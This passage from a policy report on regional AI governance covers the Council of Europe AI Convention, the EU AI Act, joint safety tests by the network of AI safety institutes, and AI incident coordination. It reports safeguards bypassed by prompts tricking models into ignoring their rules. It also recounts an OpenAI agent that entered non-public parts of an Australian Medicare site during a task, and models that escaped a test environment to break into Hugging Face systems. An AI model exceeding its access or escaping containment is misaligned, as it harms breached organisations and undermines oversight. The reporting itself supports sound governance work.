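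The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, had the same ratification threshold and took about two years and seven months to enter into force. The first five countries to ratify it were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All but Albania are now in the EU, so such countries no longer add to the count of ratifications. Still, two years without entry into force is not yet unusually slow. If the last necessary ratification arrived on 15 December 2026, the AI convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

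Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that the Convention is "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far serves mainly to signal support. In his account, governments gained a reputation for backing human rights when they signed. Ratifying takes parliamentary time and would start regular meetings that could gradually restrict what each government may do at home while its competitors remain unrestricted.

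A signature still has some legal effect, because the general law of treaties forbids signatories from defeating a treaty's object and purpose before they decide whether to ratify. That rule would be hard to use against a government that had done nothing.

### What the framework lacks

The Convention follows the framework model in its legal design, but it lacks most of the practical machinery that the Mediterranean countries built:

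| Part of the model | AI Convention |
|---|---|
| General duties | Yes |
| Conference of the parties | Provided for, but cannot start until the Convention is in force |
| Secretariat | The Council of Europe's existing staff |
| Protocols | None, though the preamble allows "further instruments" |
| Action plan | None |
| Own fund | None |
| National reports | First due within two years of joining, format undecided |
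| Compliance committee | None |

The conference would share information, help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the Convention. It would have no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's Secretary General would convene it "whenever necessary", and would have to do so if a majority of parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers asked.

The conference can propose amendments, but the Committee of Ministers has to approve them and every party must then accept them. In the Mediterranean, acceptance by three-fourths of the parties is enough, but the dumping amendments have been one acceptance short since 2008. If all 21 signatories joined the AI Convention, any of them could stop an amendment by never replying. New rules on fast-moving subjects, such as AI agents, would therefore have a better chance in a separate protocol that willing states could join.

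Funding is also uncertain. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must contribute to the cost of the conference, while members pay through the organisation's general budget. That budget has been under more strain since the organisation expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and Hoxtell reports doubts about whether it can support the Convention in the long term. This arrangement avoids the need for a new fund, but the AI work has to compete for money with everything else the Council does.

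### HUDERIA

The most practical part of the system is HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and its AI committee published it in November 2024. It is voluntary, and governments can use it even if they have not signed the Convention.

An assessment has four parts. Officials first use the system's purpose and setting to decide how much scrutiny it needs. They then consult people the system could affect. Next, they estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be, including how many people it would reach and whether it is reversible. Finally, they write a plan to prevent or reduce the harm. They repeat the assessment as the system or its use changes.

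In the welfare example, officials might find that a decision to stop a payment is easy to reverse, but that a family wrongly denied the money could lose its home within weeks. They could then have a person review every case before payments stop. Article 16 would require the city to consider the severity of the harm, and HUDERIA gives city staff a way to do it.

The organisation has tried the method with members and observers. In June 2025 it ran a "HUDERIA Academy", a training session for about 100 participants from 30 countries, including some from small and medium-sized companies. Hoxtell reports that smaller member states have used the Council of Europe's help, but that funding for more training was uncertain.

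HUDERIA does some of what an action plan would do, since it gives governments practical work before the treaty is in force. Because it is flexible, two ministries could assess the same product and reach different conclusions. HUDERIA also covers only some AI safety work. A careful assessment could find that a medical chatbot puts patients at risk, but finding out whether a frontier model can help design a weapon requires technical tests, computers and access to the model.

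### Did the exceptions buy wider membership?

Most of the disagreement about the Convention concerns a trade-off the negotiators made openly, between precise duties that few states would accept and loose ones that many might. The Commission and several EU governments, including Germany and France, put wide membership first. They could accept loose duties because the AI Act would give their citizens stronger rules in any case.

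The United States said it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, since Congress had not agreed on rules for companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the US position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. It failed to get this, but it did secure a requirement that governments declare what they will do about companies.

Campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now opposed the compromise. They argued that most of the risks come from how companies design and use AI, so a treaty that let governments regulate them lightly would fail to address the main problem. They also feared that security services would use the national security exception as a blanket excuse. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the treaty a commendable achievement but criticises its "get-out clause"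 for the private sector.

Defenders reply that a strict treaty without the United States, Britain or Japan would have added little to EU law. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but flexible enough for countries to adapt them to their own legal systems. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise stresses that the treaty's treatment of public and private actors makes sense only given where governments negotiated it.

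The exceptions helped bring in signatures. All four governments that pressed for flexibility over companies have signed, but none has ratified, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU accepted permanent gaps in the text to win support that may not last. Critics can't claim that a stricter text would have done better, since it might have had even fewer ratifications. But the experience weakens the assumption that loose duties lead to quick ratification, as did Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan's refusal of the Central Asian convention.

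The Convention is also less open to the rest of the world than its supporters sometimes suggest. For now, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft it can sign. The Council of Europe lists those outside states as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. None is in Africa, Southeast Asia or the Gulf. A country such as Kenya would have to wait until the Convention was in force and then be invited with the unanimous consent of the parties. Ghana and Cameroon have shown interest in becoming observers, which would at least let them follow the committee's work.

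### Who does what under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 countries without any ratification. It divides the work mainly by whether the question concerns a general-purpose model or a product that uses one:

| Body | Main work | Power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | General-purpose models | Can investigate, and can prepare fines and orders for the Commission |
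| AI Board, one representative per member state | Consistent application across countries | Advises and recommends |
| National market surveillance authorities | AI systems on their own markets | Can inspect, order corrections and impose penalties |
| Sector regulators | AI in fields they already supervise | Keep their existing powers and apply the Act as well |
| Scientific panel of independent experts | Risks from the most capable models | Can send the AI Office a formal alert |

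The AI Board looks most like the bodies in other regions. Its members are national officials, who compare practices and write recommendations that no government has to follow. The AI Office supplies its secretariat and attends without a vote. Unlike their counterparts in other regions, Board members discuss how to apply a law that already binds them all, so they argue about what a duty means rather than whether to accept one.

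Sector regulators do much of the checking so that companies don't face a completely new inspector. The authority that already checks a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, generally checks the AI inside it as well. Financial supervisors do the same for banks. Data-protection authorities usually check sensitive uses of AI by the police and migration services.

The Act also gives national authorities a way to get information from companies. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk product because the company behind the underlying model won't explain how it works, it can ask the AI Office, which can require the company to supply the information. Weak regional bodies have no such mechanism, so an official in Jakarta or Addis Ababa who met the same refusal would have no equivalent office to ask.

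### What can the Commission do to model developers?

Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

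The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code
- order a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk
- restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled from the EU market
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

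A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. Developers can also face fines for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

These rules change the testing game, in which each institute waited for the other to pay, because the EU makes the developer pay for most of the testing. EU staff need only check the results and run further tests where they have doubts. Even that is a lot of work for the AI Office, which had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding, industrial policy and other tasks.

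Before August 2026 the Commission's work with model developers was mostly preparation and persuasion. It published guidelines on who counts as a provider, and independent experts wrote a code of practice under its supervision, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and companies that refuse have to show it by other means.

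It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these new powers. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a formal case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. At a similar pace, the first contested decision on a frontier model would come in 2028, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The threat of a fine may still improve behaviour earlier, since companies have to decide what to document and test before they know whom the Commission will investigate.

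### Overlap under binding law

Regulators' responsibilities still overlap under EU law. If a bank in Lisbon uses a chatbot built on an American model to help decide on loans, the AI Office supervises the model and the financial supervisor checks the bank. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the financial supervisor will also check the bank's compliance with them. The data-protection authority can investigate how the chatbot uses customers' details, because the AI Act leaves data-protection law unchanged. If the chatbot wrongly refuses loans to older customers, all three may ask the bank or the developer for records, and each may suspect that the cause lies in another's field.

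Data-protection authorities have shown they will act alone. Italy's authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and these authorities have kept their powers since.

Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities under the Act, so companies in some countries did not know who would supervise them. Authorities also vary in size and expertise, and the Board cannot require a small authority to hire more engineers.

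The EU can settle many of these disagreements. If one country's authority restricts an AI system and another's objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified, and the losing side can go to the Court of Justice. The court can also interpret the AI Act and data-protection law together if they seem to conflict. This can take years, and a company has to comply with both authorities' demands in the meantime. The EU has therefore kept much of the duplication but made lasting conflicts less likely.

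Under a single clause on the Convention's overlap with EU law, EU members apply EU rules among themselves, as long as they respect the Convention's purpose and apply it fully to other parties.

### Could other regions copy either model?

Hoxtell suggests that other regions may want to copy Europe's layered system, with the Convention for principles, the AI Act for detailed rules and HUDERIA as the method. The Convention and HUDERIA would be fairly easy to copy. ASEAN or the African Union could adapt the Convention's text, and any ministry can start using HUDERIA now. But the system depends heavily on the AI Act, because the EU promises in its declaration to apply the Convention to companies by enforcing the Act. Without a similar law, a region would have principles and an assessment method, but nobody could require companies to carry out the assessment.

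The EU's powers rest on at least three conditions, and no region with a weak mandate meets them all.

The first is a court that companies and governments obey. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines, which protects developers from arbitrary decisions and makes it harder for them to dismiss a fine as political. In West Africa, governments have often failed to carry out the regional court's judgments, and ASEAN has no comparable court. The Council of Europe's softer model also has the support of a court, since Hoxtell expects the European Court of Human Rights to draw on the Convention when it interprets existing rights. Africa and the Americas have regional human-rights courts that could do something similar, so they are better placed than Southeast Asia or the Gulf to copy this part.

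A regional body also needs a dependable budget. The EU spends nearly €200 billion a year and collects the money under rules that bind its members, so a government cannot stop an investigation it dislikes by withholding its share. The African Union's import levy has not given it similar independence. The Gulf states have the money for a common AI office, but under their unanimity rule any one of the six could block an investigation into a company it had invested in.

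The EU's market is the hardest condition for other regions to reproduce. A developer that leaves the EU gives up about 450 million fairly rich customers. Southeast Asia has nearly 700 million people, but its economy is only about a fifth the size of the EU's, and each country decides for itself which products to admit. A company could accept tests in Singapore and refuse them in Cambodia. A large population therefore gives a region little bargaining power unless its governments agree to act together to exclude a product, and weak regional bodies can't make them do that.

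The EU also took decades to build these conditions. The Commission was fining companies for price-fixing in 1969, more than half a century before it could fine an AI developer, so courts and governments had time to get used to such decisions. A region that copied the AI Act word for word would lack that history, and a foreign developer might reasonably doubt that the region would enforce the law.

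Other regions can benefit somewhat from the EU's rules without copying them. The EU's code of practice is public, and the companies that signed it already have to describe their tests and safeguards to the AI Office. Much of that material is confidential, so a secretariat in Jakarta would need to ask the companies, not the AI Office, for a version they are willing to share. Preparing one would take them far less work than running new tests, though they could refuse.

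## Which AI safety tasks could a weak regional body carry out?

Most regions lack the EU's court, budget and market, but many AI safety tasks don't need them. Officials without enforcement powers can agree on a test format, but they can't order a dangerous model off the market. For tasks between these two, a weak body's chances of success depend partly on how different countries' efforts combine.

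### Total effort, weakest link or best effort

Some goods, such as disease control and a stable climate, benefit countries whether or not they help to pay. The economist Scott Barrett distinguished three types in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), he calls them aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts.

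Climate protection is an aggregate effort because it depends on the total cut in emissions, wherever the cuts are made, so each country is tempted to leave them to others. Ending smallpox cost about $100 million and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, but it depended on the weakest link, since a single country that still had the disease could have undone the whole campaign. The polio vaccines were a single best effort, since an American charity paid for research that now protects children everywhere.

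According to Barrett's chapter, the country that gains most from a good will probably pay for everyone if its own benefit is greater than the cost. If no country's own benefit covers the cost but their combined benefits do, they have to coordinate their contributions.

A secretariat can arrange joint funding without any power to tax. Suppose a set of safety tests in Malay costs $300,000 and is worth $200,000 to Malaysia, $80,000 to Singapore and $60,000 to Brunei. None of them would pay for it alone, but it is worth $340,000 to them together. The secretariat could ask for $180,000, $70,000 and $50,000, and return the money if the total fell short. No government would then gain by refusing to pay, because the project would not go ahead without its share. Brunei, for example, would lose a net gain of $10,000. In the testing game, by contrast, A could skip its own tests and still read B's. The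 three governments might still haggle over their shares.

### Where AI safety tasks fit

Testing whether a frontier model can help design a weapon depends mainly on the single best effort. If one competent institute finds the danger and shares what it knows, ten weaker tests add little. The institute also needs early access to the model, because even the best test is of limited use after release. But other countries benefit only if the institute tells them what it found. The American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, but they published only the American results for biology, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

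Tests in regional languages are an aggregate effort, because each added language protects more people even if the tests leave out other languages. The same is true of checks on the chatbots that hospitals and banks already use.

Keeping dangerous models away from criminals is a weakest-link task, because one developer can undo every other developer's care by publishing a model's weights or letting thieves copy them. A secretariat in Africa or Southeast Asia can do little about this if the careless company is on another continent. Enforcement is a weakest-link task only for some bans. A ban on an unsafe medical chatbot protects patients in the country that enforces it, whatever the neighbours do, but a ban on a tool for online fraud fails if criminals can run it from a neighbouring country.

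A single institute or government inside the region can also undermine two forms of cooperation. Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts the others' test results, so all of them depend on the least careful institute in the scheme. A common position towards developers can fail if one government offers easier terms.

A shared test format is a standard, so it fits none of the three types. Barrett's chapter treats standards as a matter of coordination, like the format game. Sweden, for example, switched to driving on the right in 1967 without being forced, because it wanted to reduce accidents with its neighbours' traffic.

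### A network that cannot give orders

The international network of AI safety institutes offers the best evidence on how much such cooperation can achieve. It is global, but it is in much the same position as a weak regional body. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Its founding statement of intent lists activities that cooperation "may include", such as shared research and jointly developed evaluations, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

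The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting against deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

Before that meeting, *Safer together* (2024), from the think tank The Future Society, proposed three ways to run a secretariat. Members could take turns, which would share influence but could disrupt long projects. They could choose a permanent host country, which would be more stable but might seem biased. Or they could place the secretariat in an organisation such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, which would bring legitimacy and funding rules but slower procedures. The network has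 moved towards the first option, with Britain as its coordinator for 2026. ASEAN has chosen a permanent host for its network, and Latin America's ministers rely on established organisations.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the network's purpose narrowed from safe AI development to the science of evaluation. The narrower purpose suits a body without powers, because governments can agree on how to measure a model while disagreeing about what to do with the result. The change may also have helped keep the United States involved. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

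In July 2026, the members completed their first agreed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to set the aim of an evaluation, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable.

### What the joint tests found

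The network has published three joint testing exercises:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| **Subject** | General knowledge, invented answers, languages | Privacy, two kinds of crime, intellectual property, resistance to manipulation | Fraud, leaks of sensitive data, cyber attacks |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and leaks, two for cyber attacks, all unnamed |
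| **Languages** | 14 in one of the three benchmarks | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| **Leaders** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore, United Kingdom |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used its first exercise to learn how institutes could test together, so it chose well-known benchmarks, two of which were probably too easy for current models. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that small differences in method affected the results. Two institutes could therefore disagree about a model's safety just because they had set up the test differently.

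For the second exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against prompts that tried to trick the model into ignoring its rules. In Swahili and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions.

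The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, which would matter to a Kenyan ministry choosing between them. But Vij and colleagues name the models without saying which results belong to which model, so the ministry could not use the finding. The tests also used one run per language and few reviewers.

The third exercise tested agents with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. In the part on fraud and leaks, the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*), so the agents did not necessarily do harm in the other 60%. In the cyber part, faults in the test environment affected 13–40% of failed tasks, so the results may understate what the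 agents could do.

The institutes also tried using other AI models to judge the answers. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the third, average disagreement across languages was about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Automated scoring can therefore help sort answers, but people who know the language still have to check them.

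Members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya did gain influence over the content by annotating Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and writing ten new fraud tasks for the third. But Singapore ran those tasks, and Kenya's reviewers assessed the Kiswahili results under scoring rules that Singapore had set. The automated judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The documents do not show whether Kenya chose its role.

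### Seven tasks, one by one

| Task | Power needed | Information needed | Money | Speed | Is a weak mandate enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common test methods** | Agreement among institutes | How each institute tests | Low | Revision at least yearly | Yes |
| **Tests in regional languages** | None for public models | Local speakers, laws and crimes | Low to moderate | Months | Yes |
| **Shared expert staff** | Right to hire and sign contracts | Members' needs, access to models | High every year | A year to set up, then weeks per test | Only with generous funders |
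| **Mutual recognition** | National regulators must accept the results | Full test records | Low | Weeks per result | For advice, but not for legal approval |
| **Common position towards developers** | Restraint by members | Terms each government has received | Low | Before contracts are signed | For modest requests |
| **Pre-release access** | A law or the developer's consent | The unreleased model | High | Days or weeks | No, except through a partner |
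| **Enforcement** | Orders, fines and market bans | Documents from companies | High | Days for an urgent danger | No |

**Common methods** are the safest place to start. After the second exercise, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concluded that shared criteria and infrastructure make joint tests easier to run and compare. But in early 2026 members and companies still had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A regional body could save time by adopting the network's guidance and adding only what its members need, such as rules for translation.

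**Language tests** require more labour but not much computing. The second exercise used 699 prompts on each of two models, which makes 1,398 answers per language if every prompt is translated. One reviewer spending five minutes on each answer would need about 117 hours, or three working weeks, and a second reviewer would double the hours. Adan and colleagues describe a South African team that tested language models with its own hardware, some rented computing and no outside funding, though it studied sentiment rather than safety. The secretariat should let each country run its own tests, keep the tools and publish the results, as Adan and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the smaller members may supply translations for years without learning how to evaluate a model.

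**Mutual recognition** could spare developers from repeating a test in every country, which is why *Safer together* recommends it. A regional body can easily ask its members to treat one another's results as advice. But if a national law requires a test before a hospital may use a product, only that country can decide to accept a foreign result. Its regulator might hesitate, because small differences in method changed the outcome of the joint exercises. The regulator could ask for the full records and rerun a tenth of the prompts before relying on the result. Few countries in these regions require such tests, so their regulators have little to recognise for now.

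**A common position** is easier to reach in a small group than in the United Nations because a threat to stop cooperating with a defector is more credible. Barrett's chapter explains that carrying out the threat harms the other countries less when few are involved. If members agree to share the terms a developer has offered them, the secretariat can also pass these on to the others. A small ministry would then know whether its neighbour had received test results or better data protection for the same price. Some contracts forbid sharing terms, so governments would need to negotiate the right to do so before they sign.

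**Pre-release access** depends mostly on the developer. CSIS reports that in 2024 the director of the American institute said all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on tests. A regional secretariat has neither that institute's relationship with the companies nor the EU's legal powers, and trade rules on source code could restrict deeper tests. It would also need secure computers and staff whom developers trust with secrets. It could more realistically send its test questions to an institute that already has access. If the developer agreed, British evaluators could, for example, run a set of Khmer fraud prompts on an unreleased model and report the failures.

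**Enforcement** has to stay with national regulators. The secretariat can give them evidence, which may be valuable to a regulator with no technical staff. But a company that ignores the evidence faces no penalty until a government acts.

### One shared team or eleven national ones?

Shared staff could make several of these tasks affordable. In an invented example, eleven states can either hire ten evaluators each or set up a common team of thirty. Each employee costs $100,000 a year, including travel and office space. Each national team needs another $500,000 for computers, software and model access, while the common team needs $1.5 million. If the states share a team, each government also employs one person to pass on requests and explain the results.

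| | Eleven national teams | One shared team |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | 110 | 30 |
| **Staff costs** | $11 million | $3 million |
| **Computers, software and access** | $5.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **National contact staff** | None | $1.1 million |
| **Total per year** | $16.5 million | $5.6 million |

The shared team saves $10.9 million, or about two-thirds. How much work the region loses depends on how much the national teams would have duplicated. If each of the eleven national teams assigned seven people to test the same global products and three to work on local languages and laws, the region would have 33 people on local work. The other 77 would do only seven people's worth of distinct work, because every team would run the same tests. The shared team could put eight people on common tests and 22, or two per country, on local work. The region would get 30 people's worth of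 distinct work instead of 40, but each person's worth would cost about $187,000 instead of $412,500.

A larger team can also hire specialists. A team of thirty could probably include separate experts in biology, cyber attacks and statistics, as well as speakers of each local language, which would be hard for a team of ten.

But each country would have one fewer person on local work and less control over the timetable. If three governments wanted urgent tests in the same week, two might have to wait. The region would also lose independent checks. Suppose each national team would miss a certain danger 30% of the time and the stronger shared team 15%. Two national teams would both miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes were unrelated, but in practice they would make some of the same mistakes, especially if they used the same prompts. A sensible compromise is for an outside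 institute to repeat the most important tests with its own methods.

Money is the main obstacle for a weak body. The shared team costs $4.5 million, not counting the national contact staff, or about $409,000 per member in equal shares. That is about eight times the $50,000 that the least willing ASEAN member would pay in the earlier example. If three rich members paid 77%, as France, Italy and Spain do in the Mediterranean fund, the other eight would owe about $129,000 each. The common budget would fall to $1.5 million if governments lent staff and kept paying their salaries. However, staff on loan might hesitate to criticise a product their own government had promoted, and they would take their experience home when they left.

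### Are the developers out of reach?

Critics can object that a region would still be testing products whose makers it cannot influence. The most capable models do come mainly from outside these regions. In September 2026, a model from the American company Anthropic ranked first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with 58 points, according to the firm's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed 46.3 points for its best model with public weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

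A regional body with enough computing power could download a model with public weights and test it without asking the developer. The network did this in its first two exercises. These models trail the leading ones, so the tests may miss the newest dangers, but they are still useful because local companies can build products on these models and criminals can download them.

Governments also have some influence as customers. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $3 million a year from each of eleven governments, and they all refuse to buy unless it provides test access that would cost it $5 million a year. Two governments would be enough to make complying worthwhile, so the demand would still work if nine dropped out. If the access cost $32 million a year, the demand would fail if even one government dropped out. A weak body should therefore begin with modest requests, such as a test report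 in the main regional languages. Buying rules are also easier to change than laws on all AI products, since a ministry can write the condition into its next contract.

Much of the harm also depends on organisations inside the region. A bank in Manila decides whether its chatbot may approve a loan, and a clinic in Nairobi decides whether a nurse checks the chatbot's advice. Their national regulators could use shared tests without waiting for an American company to cooperate.

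These replies do not cover every danger. If an unreleased model in California could help someone make a biological weapon, a regional language test would probably come too late and measure the wrong thing. For such risks, most regions will depend on foreign institutes and on the EU's legal powers for some time.

### Do treaties come too late?

The second objection concerns speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. With a rounded figure of four months, the length would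 grow as follows while institutions did their work:

| Process | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN's network, from ministers' approval to leaders' declaration | 9 months | About 5 times |
| New Mediterranean annexes, from adoption to legal effect | 13 months | About 10 times |
| The international network's first guidance, counted from its first meeting | 20 months | 32 times |
| Council of Europe's AI Convention, from opening to October 2026 without taking effect | 25 months | About 76 times |

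The same calculation for the nine years the Malabo Convention took to enter into force gives a factor of 134 million, which mainly shows that such a trend should not be extended that far. Task length is also not a direct measure of danger, and METR warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. Still, a treaty that named particular models or tests would probably be out of date before it took effect.

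A treaty can avoid this by covering only questions that will still matter in ten years, such as which office answers a neighbour's question, who pays for shared staff and who may see confidential results. The tests themselves belong in guidance that technical staff can revise without ratification.

Voluntary cooperation can also be slow. The network held three exercises in its first nine months, but Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. Its members kept working together and wrote the guidance in the meantime, but a region relying on their joint test results would have had nothing new on more recent agents. A regional body should therefore set a date for each new round of tests when it approves the budget, instead of waiting for the next summit.

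Fast progress matters somewhat less for products already in use. A hospital that signs a three-year contract for a chatbot may keep it long after the developer has released better models, so a test that takes six months can still protect patients. But the developer might replace the model behind the chatbot without telling the hospital, so the contract should require notice of any change. The hospital or its regulator could then rerun the regional tests before patients used the new version.

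## Could a regional body coordinate the response to an AI incident?

An AI system can cause trouble abroad before its developer has released it. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had assigned the model, working as an agent, to research government spending on skin medicines. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records. OpenAI also found that its models had been active on the websites of three other Australian public bodies.

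The Australian government learned of this from OpenAI, 83 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches non-public files (still 18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
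| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the national cybersecurity centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York, makes the incident public | 96 |

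The delays had different causes. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the incident. In July its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an American AI platform, and OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing old activity afterwards. For the next 29 days it knew but did not tell Australia. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September without raising the subject, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. The last nine days of delay were within the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day.

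A legal duty to report would have shortened the 29 days, and a better contact list would have shortened the nine, but neither would have shortened the first 54.

Other governments drew the same lesson about reporting. In October, countries at a closed-door meeting in Singapore asked OpenAI and Anthropic for faster reports, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI promised to alert Singapore's agencies immediately once it was confident an incident had occurred, but set no deadline. An OpenAI executive explained that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. A regional body could help its members agree on one threshold and one time limit, though only national laws could make the limit binding.

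### The AHA Centre: help with consent

Most of the secretariats discussed so far prepare meetings and collect reports. Some regions also have operational centres, whose staff watch for emergencies and start work when one happens. These centres have little more power over governments than an ordinary secretariat.

ASEAN's members signed the *ASEAN Agreement on Disaster Management and Emergency Response* in July 2005, seven months after the Indian Ocean tsunami. The treaty took effect in December 2009, when all ten had ratified it. In 2011 they set up a centre for natural disasters under the treaty, the ASEAN Coordinating Centre for Humanitarian Assistance (AHA Centre), in Jakarta. Members contribute equally to its running costs. Foreign partners pay for many of its programmes, and Japan financed a stockpile of relief goods in a Malaysian warehouse.

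Governments tell the centre in advance which aircraft, rescue teams and supplies they might lend. A standard procedure sets out who contacts whom and includes forms for requesting, offering and accepting help. Officials practise it in regular exercises. Listing an aircraft does not oblige a government to send it. Under Article 11 of the treaty, nobody may deploy help without the consent of the affected state, which also directs the foreign teams on its territory.

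The AHA Centre used this system after an earthquake and tsunami struck Palu, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, on 28 September 2018. More than 4,000 people died. The centre sent assessors within days, but Indonesia did not agree to accept foreign aid until 1 October. It then asked for specific help, including transport aircraft, tents, water treatment and generators. The centre worked with the national disaster agency to match foreign offers to that list. Many of the goods went through Balikpapan, across the strait on Borneo, because the earthquake had damaged Palu's airport. Indonesia also required foreign aid groups to work through local partners.

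The centre could not shorten the three days before Indonesia agreed, and could only prepare the offers of help in the meantime. This limit is tolerable for earthquakes because a government can hardly hide one and usually wants at least some of the help.

### Africa CDC: the power to declare an emergency

Epidemics resemble AI incidents more closely, because a disease can spread before anyone notices and a government may prefer to keep it quiet. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) began work in 2017 as a technical institution of the African Union. In 2022 the Union's leaders made it an autonomous health agency. Its head gained direct access to heads of state and the authority to declare a continental public health emergency.

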